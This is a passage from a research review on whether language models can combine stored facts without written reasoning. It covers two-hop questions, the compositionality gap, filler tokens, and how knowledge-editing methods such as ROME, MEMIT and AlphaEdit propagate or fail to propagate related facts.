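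All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts and could usually combine them using chain of thought. Without chain of thought, they did no better than chance at combining them. In the two models that could be examined more closely, the correct city was about as unlikely as a city linked to another couple chosen at random.

Balesni and colleagues considered whether the facts were stored in the wrong layers. A network can join two facts in one pass only if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. It was far lower, so the order cannot be the whole problem. They then forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only the higher layers on the birthplaces, but the models still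 failed. Rewarding a model for representing "Hay" internally while it read a question about Russ's spouse did not help either, because the model learned to do this only for the couples it had practised on.

Models did combine two invented facts to some extent when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of composition because, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

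Their last experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real ones. Without chain of thought, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, which required both facts. The model must have joined the facts, because no text links an invented person to Scala's release year. But it would have scored around 65% if it could always join facts it knew.

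Balesni and colleagues found it surprising that this worked when two invented facts failed. They conjecture that a model learns one form of "Hay" as an answer and another as the subject of a question, and cannot use the first form to look up a birthplace. This does not explain why the real facts were different. The symbolic experiments in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggest an explanation. In those experiments, a model could use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second, because its upper layers could retrieve only facts they had retrieved during training. In the Scala experiment, the invented fact was always the first hop. The second was a fact from pretraining, which the model may often have used as a second hop before. If this is right, models should fail when the invented fact is the second hop. Scala was created by Martin Odersky, so one could test this by teaching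 a model that Odersky has a cat called Pim and then asking for the name of the Scala creator's cat.

### Names that merely appear together

A model that completes a sentence correctly may have learned only that certain words go together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models 20 invented capitals and an animal each city is famous for. After training on plain statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", the models had linked the words but learned little about the relation between them. They gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

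Other models learned the same facts from a more roundabout text. In a version with real names, a passage first states that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. France appears with all three cities equally often, so counting words does not help. Both kinds of text taught Llama 3 8B to answer direct questions, but the results on other questions were very different:

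| Question | Plain text | Roundabout text |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question with multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Even the plain text produced better results on the reversed and two-hop questions than Berglund and colleagues or Balesni and colleagues found. This may be because there were so few facts, or because each question came after five worked examples.

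Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain text mostly teaches word statistics, stored in the middle layers, while roundabout text teaches true factual associations, stored in the lower third. As evidence, they trained a model on plain text, reset its upper two thirds, and trained it again. Its two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

Another possible explanation for the roundabout text's success is that it gave the models practice in using a recalled entity to start another lookup, which is where Balesni and colleagues' models failed. To predict "green" in the last sentence of the passage, the model has to recall Paris without writing it and then look up the colour of Paris. This is already latent composition, with one fact from the weights and one from the prompt.

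The method also works for real facts. On questions that combine recent changes to Wikipedia with other facts, roundabout text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6% and the 70B model's from 77.9% to 85.7%.

### Recognising a chatbot from its description

Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. In out-of-context abduction, the possible explanations come from training text. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions contained no examples of this behaviour. The researchers then filled the prompt with replies in one chatbot's style, presented them as the model's own, and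 asked the model for its name.

GPT-4o recognised only one of the three chatbots, Pangolin. After one or more replies in German, it gave that name at least 84% of the time. But it had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any replies, so the German replies account for only part of the higher figure. Replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three.

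A second experiment used further training instead of examples in the prompt. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with a vowel. A model that had read the chatbot descriptions began half its words with a vowel after four rounds, while a model that had not read them took all seven. The first model called itself Axolotl more often at first, as one would expect if it had recognised the behaviour. After the second round it did so less often, even though its use of words beginning with a vowel kept increasing. The descriptions made the behaviour easier to learn, but it is less clear that the model inferred which chatbot it was meant to be.

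### Active and inert facts

These experiments vary the new facts. Mehri and Schütze instead examined which of a model's existing facts help it learn something new. Their experiment starts with a relation that the model already knows, such as the continent of a place, and gives every answer a random new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". If $R(u)$ is the known answer for a subject $u$, and $\pi$ is the random assignment of labels, the new relation is

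$$R'(u) = \pi(R(u)),$$

so Paris and Munich both become "crab". The researchers fine-tuned models on this new relation for some of the subjects, in sentences about a fictional book in which each place has an animal as its emblem. The text never mentioned continents or explained the rule. They then asked for the emblems of places that were not in the training text. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris and other European places can get Munich right only by building on what it already knows.

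In this study, facts that support such learning are called "active", and facts the model can only recall are called "inert". The study covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned the labels in its training text perfectly, so incomplete training does not explain the differences on the other subjects.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured recall and linear readability for each original relation. Recall was the model's accuracy on questions such as which continent Paris is in. To measure linear readability, they reduced the hidden state at each subject's name to 16 numbers and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the answer from them. The score was the probe's accuracy on subjects not used to train it, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

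Linear readability predicted very well how far the new relation would generalise. The table gives the correlations across relations, from the lowest model to the highest:

| Predictor of generalisation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
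| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The other three controls were the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of web text. The result also did not depend on the choice of labels. In one model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the researchers replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories.

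Mehri and Schütze also analysed all 37,571 wrong answers. Suppose a model gives Munich the label "zebra", which stands for Asia. If fine-tuning builds on the structure that the probe reads, Asia should be among the probe's top answers for Munich. They credited each error to the explanation that predicted it, splitting the credit if several did. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when each model's wrong answers were shuffled among its errors. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So even for individual subjects, the probe's answers predicted the fine-tuned models' errors better than the original model's answers did.

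Part of the main correlation is to be expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model perform almost the same task. Both learn from the same subjects to sort new ones into groups, and it makes no difference to a classifier whether a group is called "Europe" or "crab". If European places already lie close together in the hidden states, the task will be easy for both. The study also measured linear readability without changing it, so it cannot prove that readability causes generalisation.

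The weaker result for recall is more informative. A person who knew the continent of every place would soon notice that every place labelled "crab" is in Europe, and could then label any place just by remembering its continent. The models generalised in this way only in part, or not at all. They could recall that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use that fact to label it "crab".

### Why some conclusions come with a new fact

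How strongly the training data supports a conclusion is a poor guide to which of these inferences succeed. If Uriah Hawthorne is the only composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* must be Uriah Hawthorne, but models trained on the first statement could not produce the second. Models trained on noisy distances often worked out that City 50337 is Paris, even though the distances made this only very probable.

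The changes that training must make to predict the text matter more. Training on a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" changes how the model responds to that name, but predicting the sentence doesn't require a change in how the model responds to "*Abyssal Melodies*". The model learns a conclusion along with the new fact only if the same change happens to produce both. That is most likely when the change ties a new name or label to something the model already represents and can use, such as Paris, Scala or the set of European places. When both facts are new, as with Russ and Hay, the model has no such representation to tie them to.

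This account fits most of the results, but existing knowledge is not always enough. GPT-4o's existing knowledge surely included which words begin with vowels, but the model still did not recognise Axolotl. The account also mostly explains results after the fact. Only Mehri and Schütze measured the existing structure before training and then checked whether it predicted what the models would learn.

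## Questions that require two or more known facts

In fine-tuning experiments, a model learns a few invented facts through brief training. But models usually learn the facts that matter for privacy or safety during pretraining, often from many documents. Other researchers therefore test a model without further training. They check that it knows two real facts, then ask a question that requires both. Models may do better on this test, since Balesni and colleagues' models failed to combine two new facts but sometimes combined a new fact with a real one.

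### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the compositionality gap. It is the share of joint questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it knows each fact separately:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{joint}}}{N_{\text{both}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number of questions for which the model knows both facts, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number of those questions it answers correctly.

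*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small example with 20 chains of two facts, such as Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. Qwen3-1.7B knew all 40 single facts but answered only 12 of the 20 joint questions, or 14 with a second wording. Two other small models did about as badly. Their typical mistake was to stop after the first hop and give the bridge entity as the answer, for example "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

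Larger models have a smaller gap, but it remains wide. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. In Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

### Shortcuts

Shortcuts can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Another of the 20 chains leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and texts about the tower often mention Paris.

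After their 2024 study of prompts like the one about the singer of "Superstition", Yang and colleagues designed a test meant to keep models from using shortcuts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer the United States simply because texts about Johansson often mention it. The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of a name.

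On the questions that remained, the results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in about 5% when it was a year. An average over all types would mostly reflect how many questions of each type the test contained.

Researchers have not settled why countries work so much better than years as the link between facts. One possibility is that ordinary text often connects facts through a country, as when an article about a singer mentions the language of her home country, but rarely through a year. That would fit the experiments on invented people, in which Karmim and colleagues' models failed to combine facts about anyone who had never appeared in text that combined facts.

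Detkov and colleagues built their questions from Wikidata and used a simpler filter. They dropped a chain if Wikidata directly links two non-adjacent entities in it, or if the name of an earlier entity contains the name of a later one (as "University of Warsaw" contains "Warsaw"). The filter is easy to apply to thousands of chains, but it can miss pairs that often appear together on web pages but aren't linked in Wikidata.

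### A second hop that starts too late

*Hopping Too Late* offers an explanation for why a model can fail to combine two facts it can recall separately. Given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model identifies the performer as John Lennon in its early layers. It can start looking up his spouse only after that, in the later layers. If the layers that can retrieve Lennon's marriage come earlier, the computation has already passed them. A prompt that names Lennon avoids the problem because the lookup can start at the first layer.

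The researchers tested this explanation by "back-patching". They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer and let the network run on from there, so that the layers in between processed it again. In up to 66% of the cases that a model had originally got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This count is generous, since trying many pairs of layers may produce some right answers by luck. But back-patching adds no new facts, so the models probably already had the facts they needed in many of these cases.

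This explanation resembles the one in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where the upper layers of a small model had never learned to retrieve certain facts. Looping the layers fixed that model, and is roughly like applying a back-patch to every question. Venuto and Venuto also cite evidence that larger models get better at the first hop but hardly improve at the second. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether networks work through the hops in the order of their layers.

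### Numbers as bridge entities

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt tested commercial models on harder questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) later extended this work to open models. In most of these questions, the bridge is a number. The first fact might be an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The second hop uses that number to identify something unrelated, such as the state with that place in the order of joining the union, or the person who won a Nobel Prize that many years after 1900. A third hop might lead to the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

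Answering "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Hardly any text would connect Tesla with radon, so a model can't find the answer by association. Guessing doesn't help much either, because the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

The models had to answer at once, without chain of thought:

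| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. GPT-4's score on three hops is also no better than guessing.

Missing facts explain very little of the difficulty with multi-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could write out its reasoning. When it couldn't, it did worse than Opus 4 on the multi-hop questions.

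A related test suggests that the main difficulty is looking up a fact that depends on the result of earlier lookups. When the models had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the mathematician Euler's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, the scores fell to 36% and 7%. A network can look up the two numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

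Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The model could still have reasoned without showing it. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because the model failed on four-hop questions, which would be easy with written steps.

The other caveat is that the questions come from a small number of templates, mostly about elements, US states and award winners, and scores depend heavily on which facts are chosen. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

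### Why meaningless tokens help

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 in the table were measured with filler tokens, which have no useful content, added after the question. In this case they were the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler tokens.

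Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at these tokens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks asks for the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital, so the bridge is a city. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's score on this task from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler before the question had no effect, as expected, because a transformer reads from left to right and cannot process a question it has not reached.

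The researchers translated the hidden states at the filler tokens into the words or numbers they most resembled. When a model had to add two facts, the first number was clearest at the early tokens and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing. In these cases the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them, so the compositionality gap was visible in its hidden states.

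To test whether the models use what they store at the filler tokens, the researchers copied the stored content from one question (the source) into another. Each question added a given number to a single fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. After the transplant, the source question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among DeepSeek's candidate answers, and DeepSeek gave that answer 13% of the time. The stored content therefore affects the answer but doesn't determine it alone.

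Filler, such as dots or counting numbers, seems to give the network more room to compute but not more layers. When a model writes a word such as "Lennon", it carries that result back to the first layer. Filler carries no result back because it is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it is not a hidden chain of thought in the usual sense. On a task that involved solving equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler as in an ordinary immediate answer, but were spread over more tokens.

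### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, can join longer chains than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's international airport. Harder versions replace "Belgrade" with a description, so that the model has to work out the city first. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above:

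| What the question gives in place of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The models had to give a one-word answer, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. However, these are informal results on handwritten questions, and 20 or 50 attempts at the same question test only one chain of facts. Astra may also skip steps in some of these chains.

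Astra is a looped transformer, so it can run some of its layers again after it has found a bridge entity. Looping is an obvious candidate for the cause of the improvement, given how much it helped the small models trained on invented facts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping, but that doesn't explain how the network fits in the extra lookups.

### Memory, prompts and written steps

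Open models are still much worse at combining facts from memory than facts given in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off, on chains of one to six Wikidata facts. They included a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. They then repeated the test with the facts in the prompt, using invented names so that the models could not rely on memory, and added 16 other chains as decoys.

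| Where the model could find the facts | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
| In its weights | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| In the prompt, under invented names | 100% | 4–29% |

On questions with four or more hops, no model scored above 12% from memory. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, the models could use both the prompt and their memory, and they scored 36% to 71% on six-hop questions. That is more than the sum of their scores in the other two conditions, perhaps because real names also help a model rule out implausible answers.

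The perfect two-hop score with facts in the prompt contrasts with *Physics of Language Models*, where models of up to 8 billion parameters barely beat guessing on a similar task. That paper suggested that larger models with more training might do better, and the models with the perfect score apparently do. But they still struggled to search a random network of 50 to 60 points. Given a list of its links, they could almost always name a neighbour of a starting point, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding such a point is harder than following a chain, because the model also has to rule out direct neighbours.

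Writing out reasoning steps narrows the gap, by an amount that varies with the model and the task. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same period. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. The models in each pair also differ in their training, so these comparisons give only a rough idea of how much writing out steps helps.

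### Facts in different languages

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) studied two-hop questions whose supporting facts are in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Her name, Shirley Temple, is in an English document, and her position, chief of protocol, is in a French one. Both documents are in the prompt, so the test does not measure how well a model combines facts from memory. The researchers dropped any question that their models could answer without all the documents.

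The main model, Gemma 3 27B, did somewhat worse when the documents were in different languages from the question. Changing the language of the second document, which contains the answer, lowered the average F1 score by about three points, while changing the language of the first made almost no difference.

Meng and colleagues also asked the two parts of each question separately. Gemma answered both parts correctly for up to 18% of the joint questions it got wrong. The 18% figure comes from Chinese questions with Chinese documents. It is a share of wrong answers, whereas the compositionality gap is a share of the questions for which the model knows both facts. When languages were mixed, the share was between 5% and 11%, lower than in the single-language tests for every language except Russian. So mixing languages lowers scores mostly for reasons other than a failure to combine two correct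 intermediate answers.

The opposite pattern was more common. In up to a third of the cases where Gemma got the joint question right, it failed to identify the bridge entity when asked for it separately. The first document still contributed substantially to these answers, which suggests that Gemma wasn't just taking a shortcut. It apparently used information from the document that it could not state when asked. This is a problem for the compositionality gap, which relies on the assumption that a model's answers to the separate questions show what information it can use to answer the joint one.

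The researchers then split each failed question into its two parts, had the model answer them in turn, and gave it both answers before asking the joint question again. Where the model had known both parts, this raised the F1 score from about 7% to 40%. Telling the model to think step by step helped less. So part of the difficulty is working out which two questions to ask, and an outside reasoner can do that for the model.

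### Joining facts when asked

The third of the five claims about connected knowledge was that a model can draw a conclusion by chain of thought. Current models do this reliably for short chains of well-known facts, as Opus 4.5's 96.8% shows. The fourth claim, that a model can do so by latent composition, is now true of the best models for some questions. Gemini 3 Pro can answer most questions like the one about Tesla and radon, which no plausible shortcut would allow. But latent composition is still far less reliable than written reasoning, and a model that succeeds when the intermediate fact is a country may fail when it is a year.

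The improvement from filler suggests that the model works out at least some of these answers when asked. Neither result means that a model has already drawn the conclusion. If Gemini had stored radon as the answer for Tesla, the question would be as easy as one about any other single fact, and counting to 300 would hardly help.

This difference matters for deletion because an answer that a model works out when asked need not be stored in its weights as a separate fact. If the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings is deleted, a model that can compare their parents can still infer it each time someone asks. The difference also matters for consistency, because a model that combines facts only when a question requires it can hold two contradictory facts as long as no question involves both.

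## Changing one fact and checking related facts

Researchers use knowledge editing to test whether a model's facts stay consistent when one of them changes. Suppose they change a model's answer about who the British prime minister is from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Its answer about the prime minister's spouse should then change too, but its answer about the population of Poland should not.

### How engineers edit a fact

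Most of the methods in these tests build on ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes one feed-forward block so that the key for a subject produces a new value. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains how engineers find the key and the value, using the example of making a model name Apple instead of Google as the developer of the Chrome browser. The engineers run the model on text that mentions Chrome and use the block's activity at the last token of the name as the key. They then search for a value that makes the model continue "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple".

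MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a restriction meant to protect other facts. MEND instead trains a second network to adjust the ordinary training update for a fact.

Early tests checked whether an edited model gave the new answer, even when the question was reworded, and whether its answers about other subjects stayed the same. They did not check whether the model's answers also reflected what the new fact implies.

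### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to fill this gap. They put its size at 5,000 edits, although the three parts they describe add up to 4,000. Half of these are recent additions to Wikidata, and the rest are false statements about random or popular subjects. The benchmark has six tests, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

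| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Composition II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Nicholas |
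| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The edited fact is the first hop in Composition I and the second hop in Composition II, where the model must identify Prince from the record label before it can use the edit.

The benchmark counts some answers as correct only by convention. If Prince and Nicholas are siblings, they share a parent, so some of what the model has stored about their parents must be wrong. The benchmark keeps Prince's mother the same, but logic alone does not determine whose parents should change.

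Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, the editing methods' average score was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Scores on questions using aliases were at least 87% in every setting. Logical generalisation was much less reliable. ROME on GPT-J scored 54% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

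The researchers also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This worked better than any of the weight-editing methods. For popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57% on logical generalisation, compared with 22% with ROME, and 78% on relation specificity, compared with 21%. So the model could draw many of the conclusions when the new fact was in its prompt, much as Lampinen and colleagues' model could reverse statements in its prompt.

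Under atomic storage, editing a fact would leave the model's answers to related questions unchanged. But when Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models, only 20% to 27% were old answers. In the rest, the model gave a new wrong answer or a reply such as "unknown". The comparison is somewhat biased against atomic storage, because in the last two tests the old answer is correct and so never counts as a failure.

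### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with questions that join two to four facts. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because the creator is Andrew Stanton and his employer is Pixar, which has its headquarters there. One edit changed the creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and another changed the university's headquarters to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing.

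GPT-J could recall every fact in the original chains and answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before any edits. After editing with ROME, it could recall 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on the questions to 19.9%. Editing with MEMIT gave higher recall, at 96.2%, but no higher accuracy on the questions.

Shortcuts may explain part of the fall. A model that had learned to associate WALL-E directly with Emeryville would still output "Emeryville" after the edit. Zhong and colleagues did much better by keeping the edits in a list outside the model. Their program had the model split each question into steps and checked every intermediate answer against the list.

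### Answers copied from the edit

A model can also pass some tests by repeating the edit. The correct answer in Composition II is always the new object, such as Nicholas. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that 31.9% of the answers in their RippleEdits test set appeared word for word in the edited fact. They therefore scored the questions about consequences of an edit in two groups, using a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

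| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Further training on the new fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0–22.5% | 12.7% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |

Further training appears very successful only when the test includes questions that a model can answer by copying. The scores in the last column are low partly because many questions are about obscure people and places that the model knew little about.

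PropMEND, Liu and colleagues' own method, uses a second network to adjust each update, as MEND does, but trains that network on questions about the consequences of edits rather than on paraphrases. On a new set of questions about well-known entities, it scored 64.0% when its training had covered the same entities and relations, but 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar ones. It seems to have learned to spread particular kinds of fact more than to make edits consistent in general.

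### Scores since 2025

Newer editing methods still fail to update most of the related facts that should change after an edit. Park and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on 100 edits of popular subjects from RippleEdits. It scored 21% on logical generalisation, 48% on Composition I and 0% on Composition II, compared with 100% on aliases and preservation and 60% on relation specificity. Their own method, SUIT, did slightly better on logical generalisation and Composition I but also scored 0% on Composition II.

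The order of the layers could explain much of the difference between the two composition tests. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to write facts into different layers of GPT-J. When they edited layer 5, the model correctly answered 28.3% of two-hop questions that used the edited fact first, but only 3.9% of those that used it second. At layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. This fits the explanation in *Hopping Too Late* that the model identifies the bridge entity too late to use an edit in an early layer for the second hop.

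Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average two-hop score from 16.1% to 31.6%. However, all of the gain came from questions where the edited fact was the second step, so the answer was the new object itself. Scores on the other questions fell slightly. The share of facts about similar subjects that the edit left unchanged fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The edited model probably answered many kinds of questions with the new object, including some where it was correct.

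In June 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues applied five editing methods to GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts as extra edits, so their scores don't measure the same thing as Park and colleagues'. AlphaEdit scored about 60% on logical generalisation, far above the 21% that Park and colleagues reported. Huang and colleagues' own method, which plans these edits together and skips any that look risky, reached 72% on Llama 3. Much of the inference in this design happens before the edit, when a separate procedure works out which related facts should change.

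### Facts that change when they should not

An edit can also cause wrong answers to other questions about the same subject. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited models to change the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. The models then tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured this tendency in three models edited with MEMIT. When asked about a different relation of the edited subject, the models preferred the object introduced by the edit to the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases. They did so in 18% to 21% of cases when asked about the same relation of a different subject.

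Edits can also affect facts about other subjects. After Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, the model still correctly answered only 31% of related questions that the edits should not have affected.

To predict such effects, Qin and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient of a fact shows how each weight would have to change to make the model's answer more probable. For two facts $x$ and $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, they defined

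$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is high, a small step that makes one answer more probable also makes the other more probable, whether or not the facts are related.

GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well an edit spread to facts that should change, but Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made "Syria" more likely after both, when it should have become less likely after the negation.

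CLaRE, a method from March 2026, compares hidden states instead. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, run the model on the question for each fact and record the hidden state at the last token of the subject. They use the last of the layers that earlier experiments had linked to stored facts. The score for two facts is the cosine of these hidden states:

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(x,y) = \cos(h_x, h_y).$$

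Hidden states take much less memory than gradients, because a gradient is as large as the model. For Llama 3, a gradient takes about 32 gigabytes per fact, compared with 16 kilobytes for a hidden state.

Baser and colleagues compared the two scores on three models and five editing methods, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. The table gives the range of rank correlations:

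| Side effect on the other fact | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the log-probability of its answer | 0.31–0.60 | 0.70–0.85 |
| Change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens | 0.39–0.69 | 0.80–0.92 |

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for random pairs, because the researchers chose pairs with a wide range of side effects. A second analysis in the same paper gives lower figures for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71 for the change in all scores, but still well above GradSim's. Both measures record only the size of a change, so CLaRE predicts where an edit will have an effect but not whether the effect is correct.

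Huang and colleagues studied the facts around each edit as a group. Edits did more damage to facts that should stay the same when those facts had keys close to the edited fact's key, and when they were densely packed. Facts that should change were most likely to change when their keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. They could be less likely to change when their keys were very close, because it is hard to map nearly identical keys to different answers.

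### Similar representations without a logical link

Facts can therefore affect each other because the model represents them similarly, even if neither implies the other. In GPT-J, the statement that Audrey Hepburn was born in Rue Keyenveld has a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,222 other facts. One cluster of facts linked in this way contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects. Of its links, 87.9% join facts about different subjects, and hardly any of the facts could be evidence for one another.

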